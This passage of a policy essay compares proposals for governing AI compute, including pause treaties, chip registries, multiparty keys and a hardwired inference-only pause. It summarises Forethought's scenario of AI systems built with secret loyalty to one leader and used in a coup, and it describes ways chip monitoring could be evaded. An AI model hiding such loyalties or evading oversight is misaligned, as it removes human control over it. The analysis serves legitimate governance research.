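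The scenario does have an answer for China. According to Alexander, China is currently losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement, and it has the same reasons as the US to fear uncontrolled AI. The answer for the US is weaker. The scenario gives America a wise president who sees that the alternative is worse, because it was meant to describe good American decisions and then work out how everyone else would react. This is a reasonable way to write a recommendation, but it doesn't answer Friedman's objection.

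Friedman also thinks the exposed data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear submarines keep the peace partly because they would survive a first strike, whereas a data centre in Mongolia would not. In a false alarm, each side might therefore want to use or destroy what it could before the other did. He would rather begin with narrow steps, such as access to a few civilian clusters, and treat Plan A as a distant goal.

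Others object that tracking chips is the beginning of a global surveillance state. Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that people in the technology industry tend to describe ordinary regulation this way.

A reader who commented on the project's announcement thought the plan did not go far enough. He argued that a government would take over the AI companies if it really believed that superintelligence was close and could destroy the world. The plan would let private companies keep developing AI under supervision, but the reader may well be right that a frightened government would take them over.

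### How long a pause could last

The pause from 2035 to 2040 faces a separate problem, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses with an economic model. In the model, two countries stop developing AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing. If one later restarts in secret, it has more compute than it would have had when the pause began, so it advances faster and the other has less time to respond.

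In Gan's example, the weaker country starts six months behind. Its progress each month has two sources:

progress = its own research + 0.106 × the gap between the two countries

The second term represents ideas that spread from the leader, and at first it provides 81 per cent of the progress. It shrinks as the gap closes, so a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. However, compute doubles every six months, and Gan assumes that four times the compute makes the country's own research twice as fast. So after two years of an honest pause, the same country could catch up in 5.74 months.

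As the warning time gets shorter, the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than one of them gains from the agreement. In the example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the warning time falls below 6.89 months. If the two countries also do matching, verified safety research, they can keep cooperating until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring in the original example extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. None of these cases reaches the 60 months that Plan A needs.

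These numbers are not a forecast for Plan A. Gan took some of them from the AI Futures Project's own scenarios and assumed others, including how much each country values the agreement. The general result is more convincing than the dates, because it follows from letting compute grow while capability stands still. It also makes the bargain with China harder, because the equality in compute that might persuade China to sign would make the agreement more fragile. In Gan's model, a country six months behind with as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

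A limit on chip production would give more time, and the MIRI draft allows for such a limit. Plan A instead calls for building as much supervised compute as is safely possible, partly to stay ahead of secret projects.

### Dismantling the supply chain

A more drastic way to pause AI development would be to dismantle the AI chip supply chain. Soon after the scenario appeared, a reader asked why two governments with so much political will would not simply do this. The US, its allies and China would destroy many of their existing AI chips, along with the advanced chip factories, the EUV lithography machines and the equipment for building more of them. They would also break up the teams that know how to build them.

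The argument for eliminating the chip supply chain is that a country that left the agreement would need much longer to start training. Under either supervised plan, it could start almost immediately on its existing chips. Without a supply chain, it would first have to rebuild one, which the reader thought would take 10 to 20 years. Other countries would have that long to save the agreement or stop the country by force. Governments are also better at controlling factories and machines than at deciding which of many small improvements to an algorithm are dangerous.

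The MIRI team had considered the same objection to its own draft. It agrees that a breakout might take a decade or more without existing chips and factories, but it thinks that inspectors can track the chips well enough and that the extra time is not clearly worth the loss of every useful AI service. If monitoring proved impossible, it would consider banning the production of new chips.

A member of the AI Futures Project's team replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better. The team's main worry was again hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would not matter much alongside larger, legal data centres, but if everyone else had destroyed their chips, it could have the most powerful AI in the world after a decade or so of research.

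The reader answered that AI chips mostly wear out in about five years, that spies would probably discover the project, and that a secret AI would find no large data centres or robot factories to take over. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives the first point some support. It concludes that secret factories cannot currently make the most advanced AI chips because they would have to be too large and complex. The owner of a hidden stock therefore could not replace the chips as they wore out. This seems a good answer to the team's worry, as long as governments keep watching for new factories.

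The proposal would do more damage outside the AI industry than the reader expected. Some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce chips for smartphones, so destroying the advanced factories and the EUV machines would affect many products that have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Supporters of Plan A also point out that a pause of a century would postpone the benefits of AI far longer than a pause of ten years. Whether the longer delay is acceptable depends mostly on how likely one thinks a supervised pause is to fail.

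Dismantling would also remove the problem of allocation, since few AI chips would be left to allocate. Both supervised plans leave allocation to the market, within the limits they set. The table compares them with the full proposal, under which a central authority would have to solve the allocation problem.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Full central allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | US and China, by consensus | US and China jointly, with other countries as observers | One body, under an agreed policy |
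| Who holds the chips | Present owners, with larger clusters in monitored facilities | Companies, in audited data centres | Present owners or the central body |
| What the rules cover | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, new chips and some research | All AI chips, as far as the two countries can find them | All AI chips |
| Who gets compute | Buyers in member countries; the Council may limit total production | Licensed buyers | Users chosen by the central body |
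| Training | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP; needs joint approval from 10²² | Legal up to a shared limit on capability | Only with compute granted for the purpose |
| Running finished models | Existing models may continue, with monitoring | Legal in monitored data centres | Only with compute granted for the purpose |
| Research on better methods | Partly banned | Public | Outside the body's control, unless members add it |
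| Answer to a breach | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | The other power can destroy the data centres | The body withholds compute |
| Duration | Until superintelligence seems safe to build, possibly decades | 2029 to about 2040 | No fixed end |

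## The case that central control is itself a danger

A single authority over all compute would have no rival strong enough to push back, whereas China and the United States could push back against each other under both supervised plans. Some critics oppose a single authority mainly for that reason. They worry that whoever ran it could dominate everyone else, that one mistake or break-in would affect every user at once, that large companies could capture it, and that enforcing its rules would lead to surveillance of ordinary people.

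### Domination

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that whoever controls AI could use it to take control of a country. Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the administration and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do all these jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent. A small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy.

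Compute determines how many AI workers someone has. Forethought roughly estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times the hours of a human employee, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This assumes that AI will need no more computing power than the human brain does, and it may well need more. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the company would have the equivalent of 50 to 500 million workers, more than any army has soldiers.

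Forethought illustrates the danger with an invented scenario called Project Prometheus. In 2030 the US government puts the most advanced AI development and its compute under a single authority led by a Dr Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and has those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect it. The armed forces use the models in their drones and tanks, and when Reeves falls out with the President, combat robots surround the White House.

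Reeves's authority develops AI as well as controlling the chips. A body that only handed out chips would leave several companies building models, and their systems could check each other, but the body would still decide which companies could grow. Forethought also notes that giving many people access to a model does not spread its power if a few people hold most of the compute needed to get the best results from it. An authority could let the whole world use the same model and still run far more copies for itself.

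The usual reply is to put several governments in charge, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought supports this and suggests fixing each country's share of the votes in advance. A country could gain power by creating digital citizens if each person had one vote. With one vote per country, around 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought would also have the arrangement expire after a set number of years, so that members had to renegotiate it, as members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

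However, adding members to a project leaves fewer countries outside to restrain it. If one country led in AI, others could threaten it with war, or stop supplying parts for chipmaking, until it shared what it had. A world authority over all compute would have no country outside it, so any restraint would have to come from its own rules.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks what would stop a central project from ignoring such rules once it had enormous power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems or lose customers. A monopoly would share its systems only because a policy required it, and policies are easier to reverse than competition. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western AI companies into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It is very unsure about this, but thinks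 anyone confident that a merger would be better should be less confident.

Forethought's conclusion applies only partly to a world authority. One reason it gives is that China would respond to a Western merger by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal Western models. An authority that included China would avoid much of that problem, but it would concentrate power even further.

### One mistake for everyone

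Central control would create a single point of failure, which is dangerous even if nobody wants power. Forethought warns that if a government and its army got all their AI from one project, every system they used could have the same security flaw. Chips that need regular permission to run would have a similar weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one design in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. If a single authority issued all the licences, a fault in its servers, or a hacker with its keys, could slow down every AI chip in the world.

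Supporters can reply that one body would be easier to defend, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money and government help to protect them. But it would also attract more determined attackers, perhaps before its defences were ready. Forethought cannot tell which effect would be larger for the theft of AI models. The reply is weaker for accidents, because several independent systems are unlikely to break down at the same time.

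In June 2026, a single US government decision restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's AI models. The company had released both on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. Within about 24 hours, on 12 June, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

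The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later tested several other models, including older and weaker ones, and reported that they could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and much about the original findings remains unclear, including whether anyone independent checked them. The directive's legal basis was also uncertain, because export law may not apply when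 a foreigner uses a model on an American server and the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

Politicians abroad were alarmed at how much their countries depended on American AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that some Europeans had already been worrying about a "kill switch" in Washington. More than 100 American and allied cyber-security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

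The shutdown supports the critics in two ways. First, one official took a product away from a huge number of people by sending a letter, without a public hearing. Second, the rule was aimed at only some users, but all of them lost access because the company could not separate the two groups in time. An authority over compute would often face the same problem, since one data centre serves many customers.

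But the order applied to particular models rather than to chips, so Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working, and most users had alternatives. If the same official had controlled the chips, he could have shut off those alternatives too. The case also slightly weakens the critics' argument, because it shows that a government can already cut off users around the world without central control of compute. A body with agreed procedures might have behaved better. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

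### Capture by the largest companies

A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the companies it regulates. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists lobbying for restrictions on competitors among the ways a leading AI project could extend a temporary lead. Companies would have an especially strong reason to lobby an authority that allocated all compute, because it could give one company the chips that another had asked for. The authority would also need experts to judge which projects were safe and worthwhile, and many of those experts would work for the applicants.

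Events after the shutdown show how this could begin without anyone behaving badly. Anthropic started drafting a standard with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging the severity of "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. They have invited other developers to join, and the standard may well be useful, since Anthropic is right that governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. But if officials adopt it, some of the largest companies in the industry will have written the first version of the rules for everyone.

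Rasser thinks the lack of a regulator makes capture more likely, contrary to opponents who fear that a regulator would be captured. In June, no institution existed to check Amazon's claims, so its unverified findings led the government to shut down another company's product. He calls this "the very definition of capture". He proposes an agency created by law, with its own resources, protection against industry influence, and remedies milder than a worldwide ban.

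Politicians could also capture the governing body. Anthropic had earlier tried to restrict what customers could do with its models, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. A senior Pentagon official had also called its chief executive a liar in public. Rasser says an objective observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity was behind the June order, though his argument does not depend on that.

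He makes a good case for a safety agency, but a much weaker one for an authority that allocates compute. If a captured agency wrongly blocks a model, the developer can go to court and sell its other models in the meantime. A captured allocator could leave the developer with no chips to run any of its models.

### Surveillance

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander's reply to critics of Plan A's chip tracking, accepts that enforcing a rule can do more harm than the rule itself. The American ban on cocaine, for example, led to unannounced police raids, stop-and-frisk searches and violent drug cartels.

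People who build powerful home computers fear that limits on chips would tighten gradually. Manufacturers would design chips that fell just below the authority's limit. Those chips would become the cheapest unregulated way to train AI, so the authority would have to lower the limit. After a few rounds, the rules could cover computers in people's homes.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares Plan A's chip rules with the American rules for controlled substances such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and submit to inspections. Pharmacists record each sale in a database open to every doctor in the state. The system irritates doctors and patients and sometimes causes severe shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people who don't make the drug hardly notice the rules. Chip factories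 should be easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and their owners are bigger companies.

He guesses that Plan A would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile. He adds that some of the surveillance already exists. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and physical security, and as far as he knows, none of the people who condemned Plan A commented on it.

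Central control would not extend to home computers at first. AI chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, are too expensive to put in laptops. Plan A estimates that training a single leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which no one could assemble in secret. Alexander concedes that this protection could weaken if production of consumer devices roughly doubled. Governments might then tax the devices or require chips that cannot train AI. Some owners would hate the restricted chips more than a tax, because the chips would limit what they could do with their own computers.

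He also concedes that Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. He considers this a real loss of freedom but not surveillance, since nobody would search people's computers for existing models.

The comparison with controlled substances is a good answer to the claim that governments cannot inspect chip factories, buyers and data centres without spying on everyone. It only partly answers the fear of gradual expansion, as Alexander's own concessions show. It also leaves out the most intrusive part of the MIRI draft, the tracking of AI researchers.

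If a single authority allocated the world's compute, applicants it rejected would have nowhere else to apply. To choose between applicants, it would need to know what each of them planned to do, and afterwards it would have to check that they had done it. It would therefore hold the research plans of every company and university, and of any newspaper or political party that used much AI. It could punish its critics just by rejecting their applications.

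Allocation could also encourage a black market in chips more than licensing would. Under Plan A, a licensed company with enough money could buy chips legally, so it would have little reason to smuggle them. An allocator would turn away people who were willing and able to pay. Some of them would look for chips on the black market, which would give the authority a reason to search for smugglers.

### Requiring several keys

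Multiparty control is the main technical proposal for limiting abuse. The chips would carry out a large training run only if several independent parties had approved it with cryptographic keys, much as some nuclear weapons procedures require two people to act together. Nobody has built a prototype, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. There is still no agreed way to choose the keyholders, or to proceed if one of them does not respond.

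Suppose that seven governments hold keys and any five must agree. A corrupt government would then need four accomplices to misuse the chips. But any three governments could block a run, because only four would be left. In general, if *k* of *n* keyholders must agree, then

colluders needed for misuse = *k*

refusals needed to block = *n* − *k* + 1

The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, which is eight in this example. For each extra colluder the rules require, it therefore takes one fewer refusal to block a run.

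The table illustrates the trade-off, assuming that each government decides independently and has a 10 per cent chance of joining in a given abuse and a 10 per cent chance of withholding its key from a given legitimate run. Both 10 per cent figures are invented.

| Keys needed out of seven | Refusals that block a run | Chance that an abuse succeeds | Chance that a legitimate run is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
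| 4 | 4 | about 1 in 370 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 3 | about 1 in 5,700 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2 | about 1 in 160,000 | 15% |
| 7 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 52% |

Requiring all seven keys makes abuse extremely unlikely, but it also prevents more than half of legitimate runs from starting. Giving some members a veto has a similar effect. If two of the seven members had vetoes under the five-key rule, misuse would require both of them and three others, but either one could block any run alone.

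Real governments do not decide independently. If three of the seven were allies that always acted together, they could block any run by themselves and would need only two more keys to misuse the chips.

It also matters whether the keys are used to start the chips or to stop them. If starting a run takes five keys, a deadlock leaves the chips idle, which is safe but hard on anyone waiting to use them. If stopping a run takes five keys, a deadlock lets a dangerous run continue. A sensible design might therefore make starting difficult and stopping easy. Plan A would go furthest in this direction, eventually letting either the US or China halt the chips in supervised data centres. However, a minority that can stop everyone's chips can also threaten to do so until it gets what it wants.

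Multiparty control would help most against open abuse by one government. It would help much less against Reeves in the Prometheus scenario, because the keyholders could approve a training run without knowing that the model would be secretly loyal to him. They would also need independent experts to inspect the model, and a central project tends to leave few.

### Compared with a race

Supporters of central control can accept most of these dangers and still think an unregulated race is worse. Alexander argues that if humans keep control of AI, the race will probably end with one company winning. The company's government would then either take it over or share the gains, and ordinary people would have little influence either way.

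Forethought's evidence partly supports him. By April 2025, only three companies had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult AI test, and rising costs will probably reduce the number of serious competitors. Forethought thinks there would be a serious risk of a coup even with several equally capable companies. So leaving compute without central control does not guarantee that power stays dispersed.

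Supporters of central control also worry that each separate project is another chance for someone to build an AI that nobody can control, which they fear would be an irreversible disaster. Opponents reply that competitors can expose each other's failures, whereas a bad central authority might be impossible to remove, because whoever seized power with AI could use AI to keep it indefinitely.

The disagreement is about how to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of permanent dictatorship. If an unregulated race had a 10 per cent chance of ending in human extinction, roughly the figure many experts give for AI in general, a central authority might cut this to 5 per cent. Someone who thought dictatorship as bad as extinction would then want the authority only if it raised the chance of dictatorship by less than 5 percentage points. Someone who thought dictatorship half as bad would accept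 an increase of up to 10 points. Nobody has reliable estimates of these numbers, so people's answers probably depend a lot on how much they already trust governments.

Governments could also regulate the AI race without taking control of all the chips. Forethought thinks it is feasible to curb the worst effects of competition between Western companies without merging them, and that competition can sometimes improve safety because companies have reason to scrutinise each other's systems. If ordinary regulation cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, a central authority that cut it to 5 per cent would lower the risk by only 2 more percentage points. On the same assumptions, that would justify less than 2 percentage points of extra risk of dictatorship.

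## The case for narrower controls

Most people who write about compute governance want more ordinary rules like these. They think nearly all of the danger comes from a handful of very large users. If so, a regulator that watches only those users would provide most of the safety of a central authority at much lower cost, and would have far less power that anyone could misuse.

The argument depends on how much the most capable models cost to train. GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield thinks a further 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030, to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which no university, start-up or group of volunteers could raise. Regulators could therefore concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. Each starts such a training run only once or twice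 a year, after a lot of planning, so a safety review would add little to the cost.

Belfield admits the argument would be much weaker if extra compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved a lot, or if developers learned to spread a large training run across many sites.

### Twelve options and five safeguards

Sastry and colleagues set out the standard version of this view in 2024, with Belfield as one of the lead authors. They described twelve policies, grouped by aim:

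- **Visibility.** Governments could estimate what developers are capable of from public information about their compute, require reports of training runs, keep an international chip registry, or monitor how chips are used without exposing private data.
- **Allocation.** They could steer compute towards beneficial projects, redistribute it within and between countries, change the overall pace of AI progress, or pool it in a joint project.
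- **Enforcement.** They could limit how fast chips exchange data so that nobody can join too many together, restrict chips remotely, require several parties to approve risky training runs, or enforce agreed norms digitally.

Some of these come close to central control, especially the joint project and the control of pace. The authors disagreed a good deal about which of the twelve would be desirable. They did suggest five safeguards for any policy that governments adopt:

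1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and all computing that has nothing to do with AI.
2. Develop and use methods that protect privacy.
3. Use controls on compute only for risks that justify acting in advance.
4. Review the list of controlled technologies from time to time.
5. Give people substantive and procedural protections against every control.

Central control of all compute conflicts most clearly with the third safeguard. If a company's chatbot gives bad legal advice, a court can award damages afterwards. Nobody can undo an engineered pandemic, so the case for preventing one in advance is much stronger. An authority that allocated all compute would require prior approval for both kinds of use.

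Sastry and colleagues also concede that some specialised models, including military ones, could be dangerous despite needing very little compute. Rules for the largest users would not cover these models, and a central authority would probably miss them too unless it also controlled ordinary computers.

### Registries and reporting thresholds

A chip registry gives officials the least power of the main options, because its operator could not refuse anyone a chip. Belfield would introduce it in steps, starting with a unique identifier for every state-of-the-art chip. Documented transfers and random audits would follow, and perhaps later security features in the chips.

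Apart from how owners use their chips, the registry's main gap is chips sold before it existed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already in circulation. New chips depend on a few suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their high-bandwidth memory. A registry could compare those companies' shipments with the number of chips owners declare. It could not check a second-hand server from 2024 this way, so the gap grows with every year of delay.

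A compute threshold adds duties only for developers whose training runs exceed a certain size. It is hard to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Ansari notes that the compute used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, a rate of tenfold growth in about 20 months. The EU's threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP until officials change it, so it covers more and more developers. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that the burden stays on a few companies. The MIRI draft would instead lower them to keep up with the danger, so the two approaches could lead to very different thresholds.

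Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. A company could avoid the threshold by splitting its work between cloud providers, or by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

Training thresholds could also miss gains from inference. Developers have increasingly improved results by letting a finished model do more computation on each problem. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that this shift could profoundly affect AI governance. One likely effect is that a model trained just below a threshold could perform like one trained above it, if its owner used enough computing power to run it.

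A threshold can use measures other than FLOP. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act. After a first and admittedly incomplete look, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill's full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. An early critic objected that the regulator could move the thresholds later. People have the same fear of gradual expansion about chip limits, and a narrow law does not remove it unless the limits are difficult to change.

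### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

Belfield proposes two international institutions to support national regulation. An International AI Agency would check that each country regulates its largest developers properly, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips.

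National regulators would apply most of the narrower controls. Before a large training run, a company might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do. The regulator could also require companies to protect their models from theft, audit data centres, and eventually block the release of a model that failed independent tests.

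The audits could be fairly unobtrusive. In one method, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not solve the puzzle in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work, so the company keeps its commercial secrets.

Under this arrangement, the international agency would not decide who gets computing power. It would own no chips, and a Brazilian university would not need its permission to buy some. But the agency could still refuse a country a certificate, which would cut off everyone there, including hospitals and researchers who had done nothing wrong.

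Belfield points out that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But a ban on imports works only against countries that need them, and the United States designs most of the chips while China is trying to make its own. The agreement would therefore put the least pressure on the two countries that matter most, and much of the power would stay with the governments that already run export controls.

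### Caps and the hardware to enforce them

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed a global cap on training compute, and the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is a strict version. A cap removes most of the discretion that makes a central authority dangerous, because officials cannot use it to allow a favored company a larger training run than its rivals.

The cap would not restrict anything below it, which could be a serious gap. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing models already help researchers develop the next ones, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model will take less time than the fifth before it. A cap set just below the dangerous level would therefore leave governments little time to respond if someone broke it. A much lower cap would give them more time but would forbid many harmless models.

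Enforcing a cap would be easier if chips counted their own operations. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, which would reduce a usage allowance as the chip worked. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use fewer than 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Nobody has a working prototype yet. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to become widespread, a total of five and a half to eight years.

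The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' billing records and software that distinguishes AI training from other work are ready to use. The software has reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests, although nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. The mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. They include counters on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and built-in enforcement.

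The mechanisms that enforce the most will probably also be the hardest for governments to accept. Billing records pose little threat, but few armies would want to depend on chips that a foreign official could switch off. Ansari lists concerns about sovereignty among the main threats to compute governance. The taxonomy also suggests that chips may not need to be tamper-proof. It may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as with the IAEA's inspections. Inspectors could then raise the alarm without anyone having the power to stop the chips, though this only helps if other governments have time to act.

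### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a different hardware-based approach, a "hardwired" pause that would end production of chips that can train new leading models and replace them with inference-only chips. Training repeatedly changes the numbers inside a model, while inference leaves them unchanged. Inference-only chips would restrict operations that training needs, so they would be of no practical use for building a new model, even if stolen.

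In the newspaper article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, describe chips with a single approved model built permanently into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but they are not very attractive while companies keep replacing their best models. If training stopped, a chip made for one model would stay useful for longer. The three researchers think a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

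Until the changeover was complete, governments would have to register the existing chips, check that owners were not training on them, and phase them out as the new ones arrived. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, reports the group's estimate that governments could find and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Krueger, a computer scientist who campaigns for a pause, is a member of the group.

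The statistician William Fithian gives the best reason to think small-scale cheating would not matter. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, he estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A cheat who wanted to train a more capable model would have to take over that many chips and mislead inspectors about their use for months.

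The hardwired pause leaves allocation almost entirely to the market, since anyone could buy inference-only chips. Two kinds of central decision would remain. If the chips run only approved models, someone would have to approve those models. Eichengreen and colleagues also suggest "scientific preserves", where researchers could still do declared work on training-capable chips under international supervision. The preserves would need their own small committee to decide who could use them.

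The pause would also deal with much of the problem that Gan found in Plan A, where growing stocks of compute make a secret restart more dangerous every year. If all new chips are inference-only, total compute can grow without adding to the compute that can train new models. A cheat's old chips would also wear out. The danger would still grow, because AI running on legal chips could help design better training methods for a secret project, but it should grow more slowly.

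However, it leaves inference largely unrestricted. A government could still run billions of copies of an approved model in its army or police force, so the danger of an AI-assisted coup would remain. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that the companies that own the approved models could become privileged monopolists. Dangerous flaws in models built permanently into chips might also be difficult to repair, and a model's owner might have to put filters around it or replace the chips.

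The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a quicker version for the United States alone that needs no new hardware. The first of its four options is a temporary pause while officials prepare better rules. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The same chips could go back to training as soon as the rule ended, or whenever a company thought it could get away with breaking it. The hardwired pause removes that temptation, but it would be very hard to reverse if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

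### Policies that governments would not regret

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, starts from that last worry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better ones. The institute found reasonable evidence that full automation was getting closer, but less clarity about how much it would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, proposed five tests for acting under that uncertainty. A policy should:

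1. target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

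Central control of all compute fails the first test because it covers every use. It would almost certainly fail the third as well, since governments would have built an enormous institution for nothing if the risks proved small. The hardwired pause does better on the second test because it would keep existing models widely available, but it still does badly on the third. If better models would have been safe, ten years without them would be a heavy loss, and factories would have spent much of that time making the wrong kind of chip.

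The recommendations that pass include making automated research more visible to the government, developing the technology to verify agreements, and helping society recover from disruption. IFP also wants Washington to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare for verification. If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would have the government set thresholds for dangerous automation in advance. Companies that crossed them would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading existing AI. The companies would keep their chips and, within those limits, decide how to use them.

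This is a sensible way to prepare, but the third test favours anyone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. A town pays for its fire brigade even in years without fires, and few people think it should therefore keep only the cheap parts. Strong controls on compute could also take years to build, so a government that waited for proof of danger might have only the cheap measures available.

Gan warns that if only one country adopts pacing rules, they can raise global risk, since a foreign project might take the lead. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain time and bargaining power. That might work, but China could reasonably see it as part of a race.

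### When partial measures are enough

Supporters of stronger control reply that partial measures could fail by leaving too much compute unregulated. Under the assumptions used earlier for 16 chips, someone with 49,000 H100s could have repeated GPT-4's training run in 12 days without reaching either reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

That compute was legally exempt. Some owners would also hide compute, which would matter even under a strict agreement. The table shows how long the hidden chips would take to complete different training runs if they made up 0.1 per cent of the world total, the share that supporters of the hardwired pause think might escape, or 1.5 per cent, the share in Plan A. It uses the present world total of about 15 million H100-equivalents and assumes that the hidden chips work together as efficiently as they would in one data centre.

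| Training run | 15,000 hidden chips (0.1%) | 225,000 hidden chips (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI limit | 2 days | 3 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 | 39 days | 2.6 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly Astra | 5 years | 4 months |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, Belfield's run for 2030 | about 1,060 years | 70 years |

The figure for Astra is a rough guess, based on 100,000 chips twice as fast as an H100 running for about five months.

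The case for narrow controls is strongest if only runs much larger than Astra's are dangerous. Even a hidden stock of 1.5 per cent would then take decades to complete such a run, and regulators could safely ignore most of the world's chips. If better algorithms could make a run the size of GPT-4's dangerous, either hidden stock could complete one within weeks, and a threshold that exempted runs of that size would be useless.

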